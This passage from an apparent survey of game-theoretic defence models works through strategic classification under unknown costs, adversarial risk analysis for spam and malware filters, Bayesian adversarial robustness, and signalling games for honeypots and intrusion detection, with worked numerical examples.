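The uncertainty sets so far concern a choice between targets. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) returns to a learner who fits a linear classifier and doesn't know how much money or effort it takes people to change their features. She can't experiment because she has to commit to a single deployed model, as a financial regulator might.

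The people she classifies are, for example, loan applicants, and a positive score means approval. Everyone wants to be approved, including those who deserve it. An applicant changes his features only if this turns a rejection into an approval and costs less than the approval is worth. The cost depends on the distance he moves, where a matrix Σ sets the relative cost of each feature. If r is the greatest distance anyone would pay for and w is the weight vector, nobody can raise his score by more than

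k(w) = r√(wᵀΣ⁻¹w)

under the usual Euclidean distance. The paper also covers many other distances, with the square root replaced by the corresponding dual norm.

If the learner knows Σ and r, she can raise her threshold to compensate. But a small error in Σ can ruin her classifier. Suppose undeserving applicants have an honest score of 0 and deserving ones 0.1, and everyone can raise their score by the same amount, either 1 or 1.2. A threshold of 1.05 separates the two groups perfectly if the amount is 1, but everyone passes it if the amount is 1.2. A threshold of 1.25 separates them if the amount is 1.2, but nobody passes it if the amount is 1.

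Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that data like this exist for any two different cost matrices, however close they are. For any number ε up to one half, there is a population on which each cost has its own perfect classifier. Every classifier that is perfect under the first cost errs at rate ε under the second, and every classifier that is perfect under the second errs at rate 1 − ε under the first. (The published theorem names the wrong cost in its final clause.) In the loan example, ε is the share of undeserving applicants. At ε = ½, a classifier that is perfect under the wrong cost does no better than a coin toss.

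The example also shows why a deliberately cautious guess can fail. A learner who assumes that manipulation is easy sets a high bar and rejects deserving applicants who can't move as far as she expects. Unlike the sender's edits in the spam games, which only hurt the learner, some of the changes here help her because they lead her to accept deserving applicants she would otherwise reject.

The theorem lets nature choose the population after seeing the learner's error, so Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also consider a far less contrived case with two equally large groups whose features follow normal distributions with the same spread σ. Suppose the centre of each group is 2σ from the boundary between them. With the right cost, the classifier errs on 2.3% of people. If the learner's estimate of how far people can move along the direction that separates the groups is off by σ, the error rises to 8%,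 and if it is off by 2σ, to 25%.

Such misjudgements are most likely for features that are easy to change, because k depends on the inverse of Σ. With r = 1 and a single feature of weight 1, people can raise their score by 10 if the cost is 0.01, but by only 5 if it is 0.04. The same error of 0.03 around a cost of 1 would change the result by less than 2%.

### Training against the worst cost

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld replace the single guess with a set C of possible cost matrices and look for

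min over w of max over Σ in C of the average of max{0, 1 − y(w·x + k(w))}

where y is 1 for deserving applicants and −1 for the rest. This loss is never smaller than the classification error, so a low value guarantees few errors.

The loss isn't convex, because a larger k(w) lowers the loss on deserving applicants. Adding k(w) as a penalty solves the problem. For a deserving applicant, the loss plus the penalty is

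max{0, 1 − w·x − k(w)} + k(w) = max{k(w), 1 − w·x}

which is the larger of two convex functions and therefore convex. Since the loss for other applicants is already convex, it is enough to multiply the penalty by the share of deserving applicants. The ordinary penalty on the length of w can also make the loss convex, but if some feature is very cheap to change, it may have to be enormous.

The matrix affects the loss only through the single number k(w), so the algorithm finds the worst cost for a given w by searching the range of values that k(w) can take. It then adjusts w to reduce the loss under that cost and repeats. After T steps on n training examples, the gap between the result and the optimum is at most of order 1/√T + 1/√n. A version that uses a small batch of examples at each step converges at nearly the same rate.

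The optimum in this guarantee is the lowest value of the penalized loss, which may be well above the lowest possible error rate. Sometimes no classifier is good under every cost in the set. With honest scores of 0 and 0.1 and equal numbers in each group, any bar has an error rate of 50% under at least one of the two possible costs. If deserving applicants scored 0.5 instead, any bar between 1.2 and 1.5 would work under both. A learner who assumed that people can gain only 1 point might still choose 1.1, since it works just as well under that assumption. Worst-case training helps when some classifier works under every cost but looks no better than the alternatives under the learner's best guess.

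### Sets of priors

Each cost matrix produces its own distribution of altered features, so Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's problem is a case of distributionally robust optimization, which means choosing the option with the best worst-case result over a set of distributions. The defender can apply the same idea to her prior if she doesn't trust a single set of probabilities but knows more than which types are possible.

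*Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (2015) presents a model between Harsanyi's games and those of Aghassi and Bertsimas. Each player has a set of probability distributions over the payoffs and maximises the lowest expected payoff over that set. If the set contains only one distribution, the player maximises the expected payoff under it, as in a Bayesian game. When every distribution is included, the worst one puts all its probability on the worst payoffs, so the player follows the worst-case rule.

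The bank that faces spenders and testers can use such a set. Its original strategy costs €174 per attack if the split is even and €204 if all thieves are spenders. The strategy that ignores the prior costs €184 whatever the split. Suppose half of the 100 past thieves the bank has identified were testers. A 95% confidence interval for the share of testers is then about 40% to 60%. Over that range, the original strategy costs at most €180, and no other strategy has a lower maximum, so the bank can keep it without assuming that the split is exactly even.

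If the bank allowed for any share of testers among the thieves, from none to all, it would switch to the €184 strategy. How cautious the bank is therefore depends on the set it chooses. A confidence interval covers only sampling error, so it doesn't allow for a new gang of spenders next month, who could push the share of testers below 40% and the cost of the original strategy above €180.

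## Modelling the attacker without a shared prior

The bank estimated the share of testers by counting thieves it had already identified. A defender with no such record has to work out her probabilities from what she thinks an attacker wants. If both sides move simultaneously, a Bayesian game also requires her to assume that he knows those probabilities. Adversarial risk analysis drops this assumption. The defender treats the attacker's action as an uncertain event and forecasts it by solving his decision problem many times, with different guesses about his payoffs and beliefs.

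Adversarial risk analysis builds on an idea that Kadane and Larkey, and also Raiffa, proposed in 1982: a player should put subjective probabilities on an opponent's actions and then maximise her own expected utility (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*). They gave no procedure for finding those probabilities, but adversarial risk analysis does.

### Forecasting an attack

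For a detector, the procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the attacker's decision problem. His expected utility from attack a is p · u(caught, a) + (1 − p) · u(missed, a), where p is his own estimate of the chance that the detector catches it.
2. Put a probability distribution on everything in this formula that the defender doesn't know, which usually means both utilities and p.
3. Draw one value from each distribution and find the attack with the highest expected utility.
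4. Repeat this K times. The share of draws in which attack a comes out best is the forecast probability of a.
5. Choose the defence with the lowest expected cost under that forecast.

More draws bring the forecast closer to what the defender's distributions imply, which may still be far from what the attacker will do.

Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*, apply these steps to a document-management firm with 60 staff and 90 computers. A competitor may try to knock the firm's service offline by flooding it with traffic. The competitor sees the firm's security controls before deciding, so the firm must make a separate forecast for each combination of controls it could buy. It then picks the controls and insurance policy that together have the highest expected utility.

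Banks and colleagues show that the method gives the same answer as a Bayesian game when the attacker can see the defence, as here. Each draw of utilities and beliefs corresponds to one of Harsanyi's types, and the defender's average loss is the same whether she adds up her losses by type or by attack. In such games, the method contributes a way to construct the prior.

The two approaches can give different answers when both sides move simultaneously. The attacker then has to guess the defence, and the defender's forecast depends on what she thinks he will guess. In their review of adversarial machine learning, Rios Insua and colleagues classify attacks as simultaneous-move when the attacker can query a detector but knows nothing else about it.

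### Tracing a message back to its originals

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, built a spam filter this way. The filter sees a message x′, which a spammer may have edited, while the training data show only unedited messages x. To find how often spam arrives in the form x′, the defender adds up every original that could have become x′:

p(x′ | spam) = Σₓ p(x → x′ | x, spam) · p(x | spam)

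The second factor comes from the training data, and the first is the forecast probability that a spammer who starts with x will turn it into x′. Legitimate senders don't edit their mail to get past the filter, so p(x′ | legitimate) comes straight from the data. The filter blocks x′ if

L_miss · p(spam) · p(x′ | spam) > L_false · p(legitimate) · p(x′ | legitimate)

where L_miss is the loss from a missed spam message and L_false the loss from blocking a legitimate one. If the defender knew the spammer's payoffs and beliefs exactly, every forecast probability would be 0 or 1. Dalvi and colleagues assumed this in 2004, in the model that Naveiro and colleagues set out to generalise.

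Suppose that 1,000 messages include the following, before any editing:

| Words in the message | Spam | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| "pills" only | 120 | 6 |
| "pills" and "meeting" | 10 | 60 |

A spammer can edit a message only by adding "meeting". A spam message that arrives with both "pills" and "meeting" therefore originally contained either both words or only "pills". A filter that ignores editing compares 10 spam messages with 60 legitimate ones and lets the message through.

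To forecast the editing, the defender simulates a spammer who has written "pills" only. He gains nothing from a blocked message. Five draws might look like this:

| Gain if delivered | Cost of adding the word | His estimate of being blocked without it | His estimate with it | Expected payoff without it | Expected payoff with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
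| 6 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.50 |

The spammer adds the word in three draws out of five, so the forecast is 60%. (A real forecast would use perhaps 1,000 draws.) Of the 120 spam messages with only "pills", 72 then arrive with both words, bringing the total with both words to 82 spam and 60 legitimate messages. If blocking a legitimate message is as bad as letting spam through, the filter should now block messages with both words. It should also keep blocking messages with only "pills", since 48 of those are still spam and 6 are legitimate.

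As in the regression game, planning for the average attacker does worse. The average spammer in the table always adds the word, so a defender who planned for him would block messages with both words but let through those with only "pills". If 60% is the right figure, she makes 108 errors per 1,000 messages, compared with 88 for the filter that ignores editing and 66 for the one based on the full forecast.

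### Encoding a guess and its spread

Few experts can write down a probability distribution, but many can give a best guess and say how far off it might be. Naveiro and colleagues turn these two numbers into a gamma distribution for the spammer's gain, which can't be negative. For a guess m with variance v, its parameters are

α = m²/v and β = m/v

In the paper's spam example, m = 5 and v = 0.01, so α = 2,500 and β = 500. (The paper prints β as 0.002, which is the reciprocal, 1/500.) The standard deviation is only 0.1, so the defender is about 95% sure that the gain lies between 4.8 and 5.2. Hardly any defender would know a spammer's gain that precisely. With a standard deviation of 2, α would be 6.25 and β would be 1.25.

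The spammer's estimate of being blocked lies between 0 and 1, so it gets a beta distribution. For a guess r with variance v, the parameters are

δ₁ = r·n and δ₂ = (1 − r)·n, where n = r(1 − r)/v − 1

A guess of 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.07 gives n ≈ 43, with δ₁ ≈ 29.5 and δ₂ ≈ 13.9. Here n acts roughly like the number of past observations behind the guess. Naveiro and colleagues also cap the variance, because a beta distribution with too large a variance concentrates near 0 and 1. It would describe a spammer who is nearly certain either of being blocked or of getting through.

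### What he thinks she will do

The guess r is the hardest number to supply, because it brings back the regress that Harsanyi's lottery was meant to stop. To get r right, the defender would have to know what the spammer thinks she thinks he will do.

Naveiro and colleagues stop the loop at the first step by setting r to the share of spam among all the messages that could have led to x′, counting every possible original in full. In the example, r is 130/190 ≈ 0.68 for a message with both words and 120/126 ≈ 0.95 for one with only "pills", which are the averages in the table of draws. A defender who knows more can model further rounds of reasoning. When her information runs out, they suggest she use a non-informative distribution, such as one that treats all probabilities as equally likely.

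The result can depend on where this reasoning stops. If the spammer expects a filter that ignores editing, he adds the word. A defender who foresees this blocks messages with both words and lets messages with only "pills" through. If the spammer foresees that filter, he leaves his message alone. If the defender foresees that in turn, the defender goes back to the filter that ignores editing, and the two filters alternate forever.

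A non-informative distribution is not neutral either. If the defender treats every value of the spammer's two estimates as equally likely and uses the average gain and cost, the spammer adds the word about 35% of the time. Messages with both words then include about 52 spam messages and 60 legitimate ones, so the filter lets them through.

Banks and colleagues relate this regress to level-k thinking, in which a level-0 player doesn't reason about the opponent and each higher level responds to the one below. They cite evidence that people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. The defender can also allow for attackers at different levels. In the example, suppose half of spammers add the word and the other half reason one level higher and leave the message unchanged. She then receives 70 spam and 60 legitimate messages with both words, and 60 spam and 6 legitimate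 messages with only "pills". She should block both kinds, which neither of the alternating filters does.

### The dispute over consistent beliefs

Banks and colleagues name Harsanyi and Myerson among the critics of this approach to games. Game theorists object that nothing makes the defender's beliefs consistent with each other. She may predict behaviour that makes sense only if the attacker is wrong about her, even though he can reason about her as well as she can about him.

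The example has this flaw. Suppose blocking a legitimate message is 1.5 times as bad as missing a spam message. Letting messages with both words through then gives a loss of 82, in units of one missed spam message, and blocking them gives a loss of 90, so she lets them through. But her forecast of 60% assumes that spammers expect about two-thirds of these messages to be blocked, a mismatch that an equilibrium rules out. Once spammers notice that all these messages arrive, every spammer in the table adds the word, and her loss rises to 130.

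Naveiro and colleagues are among those who reply that common knowledge is unrealistic in security. Banks and colleagues add that a game can have several equilibria and that people in experiments often don't play any of them. They concede that none of their criticisms of game theory is decisive.

This reply is convincing for a spammer's first message but less so for his thousandth, because by then he has seen which messages get through. A defender can accept the case against a common prior and still ask what the spammer would do if he knew her filter. One version of the method, the mirror equilibrium described by Banks and colleagues, does require her model of him to be consistent with her model of his model of her.

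Some requirements of rational play hold without any shared knowledge. If the defender gives every attack a positive probability, she won't choose a defence when another does better against some attacks and at least as well against the rest. She gives an attack zero probability if the most the attacker could get from it is always less than the least he could get from another attack. The interval method excluded target C by the same reasoning.

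### The cost of simulating him

The filter needs a forecast for every possible original of each message it receives. If it makes K draws for each of |X′| possible originals, and each draw takes G units of computation, classifying one message takes K × |X′| × G units. A filter that tracks 54 words would face 2^54 possible originals, or about 18 quadrillion, if spammers could add and remove words freely. If they can add at most one word, a message containing 20 of the tracked words has only 21 possible originals. If they can add up to two, it has 211, and at 1,000 draws each the filter must solve 211,000 decision problems to classify that message.

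Naveiro and colleagues reduced this burden by sampling the originals instead of listing them all. They also stop sampling once the evidence for spam is clearly above the threshold. This saves time only on messages the filter blocks, because they have no similar test for letting a message through early. With samples half the size of the full list, the typical message took half as long, and the average speed-up was about fivefold because a few messages finished almost immediately. With few draws, an attack that never comes out best would get a forecast probability of exactly zero, so they suggest adding 1 to every count.

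The problem is worse when the defender also has many options. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, studied two commanders who, one after the other, divide their forces among several targets in steps of 10%. A full calculation takes about a million operations for two targets and 10 quadrillion for five. El-Amine's sampling method tries every allocation briefly, then uses most of its computing time on the promising ones. With five targets, it found the true optimum in 44 hours, whereas an exact method that used the special form of this example took 43 days. Both methods are too slow for a detector that must answer in milliseconds.

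### Moving the work to training time

Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, extended the filter to any classifier and to more than two classes. To find originals, their first method draws examples from a model of clean data, simulates the attack on each, and keeps those for which the result closely resembles x′. The classifier then averages its predictions over the kept examples.

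The new method was tested on software files with 76 yes-or-no features, which the classifier had to label as harmless or as one of three kinds of malware. Without the method, the classifier's accuracy was 68% on unaltered files. When simulated attackers could change one feature, accuracy was 52% without the method and 66% with it. The attackers' payoffs and beliefs were at the centre of the distributions the defender assumed for them, so the result applies to a defender whose guesses are about right.

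A shortcut that needs less computation is to treat every file one change away from x′ as an equally likely original, but this achieved only 52%, no better than no defence. Distance is more useful for listing candidate originals, as *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) proposes, while the attack forecast still determines their weights.

Trial and error fails for images because a simulated attack almost never reproduces the observed image. Gallego and colleagues' second method instead simulates attacks on known training images, which is much easier than recovering an unknown original, and trains a neural network to give similar outputs before and after each attack. The strength of the attack and its number of steps are random. The attacks also target varying versions of the network, because a real attacker may not know its exact weights.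 Once trained, the network classifies new images directly, without simulating an attacker.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, put defences in operation and defences in training into one model. They describe the attacker by a probability distribution over altered versions of each input. A defence in operation uses this distribution to infer the original input from the observed one, x′. Their version keeps the whole training set available and calculates how likely each training example was to become x′, but for many realistic attacks there is no formula for that probability. A defence in training only needs to draw samples from the distribution, and it predicts as fast as an undefended model.

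They compared the defences on images of handwritten digits. The attacker knew the network and used 50 small steps to find a damaging change.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% |
| Training on one-step attacks | 87% | 14% |
| The same with random noise added to the attacks | 96% | 67% |
| Training on a mixture of random attacks | 97% | 70% |
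| Inferring the original in operation (two versions) | 87–89% | 77–81% |

Inferring the original protected best against this attack but made more mistakes on clean images. With added noise, a defender who trained on a single kind of attack did far better against a stronger one. But the comparison favours the new methods, because Arce and colleagues trained their conventional baseline only on one-step attacks, while the standard method uses several steps. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the gain would remain against a stronger baseline.

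In the versions tested, these training-time methods also leave out the attacker's payoffs, which were part of the original idea. Their distributions cover only the kind and strength of the attack. A defender who learns that spammers now earn half as much per message can change one number in Naveiro and colleagues' filter. With the newer methods, she would have to work out how lower earnings change the attacks and then retrain the network.

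## Signalling games for honeypots and intrusion detection

A defender on a computer network can change what an attacker believes about her, whereas the defender in Naveiro and colleagues' spam filter could only estimate what the spammer believed. *Game-theoretic Foundations for the Strategic Use of Honeypots in Network Security* describes a honeypot as a fake machine that distracts attackers from the real ones and collects information about them. It works only if the attacker can't tell that it is a decoy.

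In a signalling game, the sender has private information, called her type, and chooses a message. The receiver sees the message but not the type, revises his belief about the type, and acts. In the honeypot version, the defender is the sender, each machine's type is real or decoy, and the message is how the machine looks from outside. In *A Game Theoretic Investigation of Deception in Network Security* (Carroll and Grosu, 2011), the defender can make a decoy look like a real machine or a real machine look like a decoy.

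### Pooling and separating

Carroll and Grosu worked out which strategies can form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. This is a set of strategies and beliefs with three properties:

- Each type of sender chooses the message that is best for her, given how the receiver responds.
- After each message, the receiver takes the action that is best for him, given his belief.
- His belief follows from the prior and the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule, for every message that she sometimes sends.

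Bayes' rule gives no answer after a message that she never sends, so the definition allows him any belief there.

In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same message and the receiver learns nothing. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different message and the receiver learns the type. Partially separating equilibria are between the two, with the types sending the same messages at different rates.

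A simplified honeypot game shows which of these can occur. Suppose the attacker gains 6 from attacking a real machine, loses 4 from attacking a decoy, and gets 0 if he stays away. The defender wants him to attack decoys and leave real machines alone. A share p of her machines are decoys, and disguising a machine does not affect her payoff.

This game has no separating equilibrium. If every machine looked like what it was, the attacker would target the ones that looked real, and the defender would do better to swap their appearances. If real machines looked like honeypots and honeypots looked real, the attacker would target the ones that looked like honeypots, and the defender would again do better to swap.

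In equilibrium, the defender can make every machine look real. If a share p of them are decoys, an attack is worth 6(1 − p) − 4p = 6 − 10p to the attacker, so he attacks if p is below 0.6 and stays away if it is above. When p is below 0.6, the equilibrium also depends on what he would do if a machine looked like a decoy. If he would spare it, the defender would make her real machines look like decoys. He must therefore be willing to attack it, which requires him to believe that it is not too likely to be a decoy. The definition of equilibrium permits this belief, although nothing in the game gives him a reason to hold it.

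In another equilibrium, all machines look like decoys, and the attacker attacks just as often. Free disguises can't affect how often he attacks, except when p is exactly 0.6. If he attacked machines with one look more often than those with the other, the defender would give that look to all her decoys and the safer one to all her real machines, and he would notice. The disguises matter only because they stop him from telling the machines apart, so whether he attacks depends on the share of decoys.

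Costly disguises can restore separation. If disguising a decoy costs the defender more than she gains from an attack on it, and disguising a real machine costs her more than an attack on it would, she disguises neither, so the attacker can tell them apart.

### A test that sees through some disguises

Disguises are rarely perfect. Many honeypots run on virtual machines, which attackers have tools to detect, and Pawlick and Zhu's *Deception by Design* (2015) describes how an attacker could detect them by measuring timing.

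Suppose all machines look real, 60 out of 100 are decoys, and the attacker has a test that flags 80% of decoys and 10% of real machines.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 60 decoys | 48 | 12 |
| 40 real machines | 4 | 36 |

Only 12 of the 48 unflagged machines are decoys, so the probability that one is a decoy falls from 0.6 to 0.25. Attacking one now has an expected payoff of 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 4 = 3.5. The attacker leaves the flagged machines alone because 92% of them are decoys.

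To deter him again, the defender has to bring the probability after no flag back up to 0.6:

0.2p / (0.2p + 0.9(1 − p)) ≥ 0.6

This requires p ≥ 0.87. In terms of decoys per real machine, she needs

(gain from a real machine / loss from a decoy) × (real machines that pass the test / decoys that pass it)

where the second fraction compares pass rates. Without the test, that is 6/4 = 1.5. With it, it is 1.5 × 0.9/0.2 = 6.75. A network with 40 real machines would need 270 decoys instead of 60. If the test caught 95% of decoys, it would need 1,080.

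Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) studied the general game in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*. Their test checks for deception, meaning any mismatch between a machine's appearance and its type. In the example, it would therefore also flag 80% of real machines that pose as decoys, but only 10% of decoys that look like decoys. The game becomes the ordinary signalling game if the test gives alarms at random, and one where the sender can't lie if the test is perfect.

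They prove that there is no pooling equilibrium if the decoy share is in a middle range, which is 25% to 87% in this example. Suppose all machines look real and the attacker attacks those that pass the test, which are 90% of the real machines and 20% of the decoys. The defender would then gain by changing how some machines look, however often he would attack an unflagged machine that looked like a decoy. If he would attack it often, she would stop disguising her decoys, because she wants him to attack them. If he would attack it rarely, she would make her real machines look like decoys.

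So both sides randomise. With 60% decoys, the defender disguises each kind of machine 9/11 of the time, or about 82%. (The formulas printed in the paper would give 8/9, but at that rate the attacker would not be indifferent where he has to be.) He then responds as follows:

| The machine looks | Test result | Probability that it is a decoy | How often he attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| real | no flag | 60% | 10/11 |
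| real | flag | 98% | never |
| like a decoy | no flag | 60% | 1/11 |
| like a decoy | flag | 4% | always |

Overall, he attacks 82% of the real machines and 18% of the decoys. The test raises his payoff at this share from zero to about 1.5 per machine.

The defender disguises so many of her machines because the test misses 20% of disguised machines but wrongly flags only 10% of honest ones, so an attacker who trusts it is fooled more often by a disguise than by an honest look. If the test instead missed 10% and wrongly flagged 20%, an honest look would fool the attacker more often, and the defender would disguise only 2/11 of her machines. The attacker would still hit 82% of the real machines and 18% of the decoys. Pawlick and colleagues prove that, when the attacker loses equally from both kinds of mistake, senders are mostly honest if the test has few misses and mostly dishonest if it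 has few false alarms.

### When the attacker's test helps the defender

*Deception by Design* found that, surprisingly, the defender may be better off when the attacker can detect deception. *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security* (2017) found the same, and also that the attacker always benefits from evidence of deception.

In the example, if half of the machines are decoys, an attacker without the test attacks everything, because 6 − 10 × 0.5 is positive. With the test, he spares 18% of the real machines. Suppose the defender loses 10 when he attacks a real machine and gains 1 when he attacks a decoy. Her expected loss per machine then falls from 4.5 to 4.0 when he has the test. If she runs decoys mainly to study attackers, and gains 5 from an attack on one, her loss rises from 2.5 to 3.6, because he avoids most of them.

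If slightly more than 60% of the machines are decoys, an attacker who has no test for telling them from real machines will not attack at all, so any defender who wants to protect her real machines would prefer him to have no test. Whether a leak hurts her depends on how many decoys she has and what she uses them for.

### Does the attacker know how many decoys there are?

All these calculations assume that the attacker knows the share of decoys. This assumption is the weakest part of the theory, because a defender has no reason to publish that number and the attacker can't count the decoys without being able to tell them from real machines.

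To decide on a single attack, he needs only his average estimate of p, the share of decoys, because his expected payoff, 6 − 10p, is linear in p. But that average may be far from the truth. If he thinks 30% of the machines are decoys, he will attack even if the true share is 70% and the defender will probably catch him. If he thinks the share is 70%, she could deter him without any decoys.

Deterrence then has the same weakness as in the case of the bank that flags large payments. If decoys cost money to run and the attacker always stays away, the defender would save money by removing them. She can therefore deter him completely only if she commits to keeping a set share of decoys and he can see that she has.

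In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) assume that the defender commits to the probabilities with which it places decoys. The attacker sees these probabilities but not the decoys' locations. Rahman and colleagues concede that players can rarely share an exact model of the game, and they test placements designed for an attacker who makes mistakes.

The attacker could also learn the share of honeypots from experience. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) studies honeypots that protect cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment. It finds three kinds of equilibrium, depending on the share of honeypots, and calculates the share and the signals that are best for the network on average. The players then learn by fictitious play, in which each responds to the frequencies of the other's past actions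 and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. They converge to the equilibrium that is best for the defender, as long as the share varies a little around its optimum.

This result applies to play that continues indefinitely, but an intruder may have only a few attempts before the defender removes him. If he explores ten machines chosen at random and finds that five are decoys, a 95% confidence interval for the share of decoys runs from 19% to 81%. Whether he should attack depends on where in that range the true share lies.

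The attacker's estimate of the share of decoys matters less when he can partly see through the disguise. Suppose again that all machines look real and he has the 80% test. If he thinks that fewer than 16% of machines are decoys, he attacks even the flagged ones, and if he thinks that more than 87% are, he attacks none. Between those values, he attacks exactly the machines that pass. The defender can then predict his choice from a very rough idea of his belief, but she is unlikely to deter him by changing it.

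### Is this neighbour malicious?

In intrusion detection, the defender is the one who doesn't know her opponent's type. Liu, Comaniciu and Man (2006), in *A Bayesian game approach for intrusion detection in wireless ad hoc networks*, consider networks of mobile devices, or nodes, that monitor one another. Each node can run an intrusion detector, but this uses a lot of energy, so it has to decide when monitoring its neighbour is worthwhile without knowing whether that neighbour is malicious. They analyse both a single encounter and a repeated one.

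A small game with made-up numbers illustrates the single encounter. The defender believes her neighbour is malicious with probability μ. If an attack succeeds, she loses 10 and he gains 10. Monitoring lowers her payoff by 1 and stops 80% of attacks, and he loses 10 if she catches him. A regular neighbour never attacks.

If a malicious neighbour always attacks, monitoring saves her 8μ on average, so it is worth its cost only if μ is above 1/8. Below that, she never monitors and he always attacks. Above it, he can't attack every time, because she would then always monitor, and an attack under monitoring has an expected payoff of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6. In equilibrium, each side makes the other indifferent:

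- A malicious neighbour attacks with probability 1/(8μ), which makes monitoring just worth its cost.
- The defender monitors with probability 5/8, which makes an attack worth nothing to him, since 3/8 × 10 − 5/8 × 6 = 0.

At μ = 0.25, he attacks half of the time. If she grows more suspicious and μ rises to 0.5, he attacks a quarter of the time, but she still monitors 62.5% of the time. Once she monitors at all, how often she does so depends on his payoffs, not on how suspicious she is. If a successful attack were worth 30 to him instead of 10, she would have to monitor 94% of the time. So uncertainty about his goals remains a problem even if she has a good estimate of μ.

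In the repeated game, she also learns from what her monitor reports. Suppose it gives a false alert 5% of the time when there is no attack. If a malicious neighbour attacks with probability s, he triggers an alert with probability a = 0.8s + 0.05(1 − s). After an alert, her new belief is

μ′ = μa / (μa + 0.05(1 − μ))

and after a quiet round it is

μ′ = μ(1 − a) / (μ(1 − a) + 0.95(1 − μ))

With μ = 0.25 and s = 0.5, an alert raises her belief to 0.74 and a quiet round lowers it to 0.17. If both sides play each round as if it were the last, he attacks more often after a quiet round, with probability 0.74. A second quiet round is therefore stronger evidence that he is harmless, and lowers her belief to 0.08.

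That is below 1/8, so she stops monitoring. She then gets no more alerts, and her belief stays at 0.08 however often he attacks, unless she notices the damage some other way. A malicious neighbour could exploit this by behaving well for two monitored rounds. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of the whole repeated game, she would foresee this and treat early good behaviour as weaker evidence.

Liu and colleagues propose that the defender use a lightweight monitoring system to estimate what the neighbour is doing and a heavyweight one as a last resort. The lightweight system keeps her belief up to date even when the heavyweight one is not worth running.

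Huang and Zhu (2018) model a game in which both sides have incomplete information. The defender uses honeypots and fake files to keep the attacker uncertain about the defender, but is also uncertain about the attacker, who acts stealthily.

### Deception over many steps

An intruder inside a decoy keeps revising his belief about whether it is real as he looks around. Horák, Zhu and Bošanský (2017), in *Manipulating Adversary's Belief*, propose that the defender engage such an intruder instead of relying only on barriers that he can study and get around. In slides from 2022, TECoSA, a research centre at the Swedish university KTH, describes their model as a one-sided partially observable stochastic game, in which one player sees the true state of the system and the other observes it only partially. The game is zero-sum and has no fixed end, and both players discount later payoffs.

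In such a game, the informed player has to manage the uninformed player's belief. Suppose an intruder thinks there is a 25% chance that he is in a decoy. In each hour, a decoy has a 10% chance of showing a sign that it is fake, and a real machine never shows one. After ten hours without a sign, his estimate falls to about 10%, and he may take risks he would have avoided at the start.

The defender also has to decide how much of this trust to risk at once. Suppose she can show the attacker a tempting fake file each hour, which yields information worth 3 to her but exposes the decoy half of the time. A duller file yields 2 and exposes the decoy 10% of the time. A defender who thinks only about the current hour chooses the tempting file. But if each hour counts 90% as much as the one before, always using the tempting file has a total value of 3/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 5.5, while always using the dull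 one has a total value of 2/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 10.5. In the numerical tests in *Foresighted Deception in Dynamic Security Games* (2017), a defender who plans ahead also does substantially better than one who doesn't.

This arithmetic assumes that the intruder does not anticipate deception. If he knows that defenders use dull files to keep intruders busy, he will be less reassured by finding nothing suspicious. Solving the full game requires finding the defender's deception and the intruder's beliefs together, which is much harder than comparing two sums.

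### Telling people part of the rule

Signals can also help a defender who has no decoys. In strategic classification, which Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld studied with unknown costs, people change their features to get a favourable verdict. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) ask how much a learner should reveal about a classifier she has already chosen, when the people she classifies share a prior over which one it might be.

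Her message is a set H of classifiers that must include the true one. She can leave things out, but she can't lie. People then rule out everything outside H and scale up the remaining probabilities, so a classifier h in H now has probability π(h)/π(H), where π is their prior. Each person moves to the point x′ that maximises

(probability that a classifier in H accepts x′) − (cost of moving to x′)

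In one of the paper's examples, an unqualified applicant has a score of 0 and a qualified one has a score of 0.4. Raising a score by some amount costs that amount, and acceptance is worth 1. The applicants think that the learner's bar is at 0.1 with probability 0.2, at 0.5 with probability 0.1, or at 0.7 with probability 0.7. With the true bar at 0.5, the results are:

| She announces | The unqualified applicant moves to | The qualified applicant moves to | Correct decisions |
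|---|---|---|---|
| the exact bar, 0.5 | 0.5 (accepted) | 0.5 (accepted) | 1 of 2 |
| nothing | 0.7 (accepted) | 0.7 (accepted) | 1 of 2 |
| "0.1 or 0.5" | 0.1 (rejected) | 0.5 (accepted) | 2 of 2 |

The partial announcement raises the probability of the lowest bar to 2/3. For the unqualified applicant, going to 0.1 is now worth 0.67 − 0.1 = 0.57, while going to 0.5 is worth only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The qualified applicant can be certain of acceptance by going just 0.1 further, so he does. The lowest bar works like a honeypot because it attracts only applicants the learner wants to reject.

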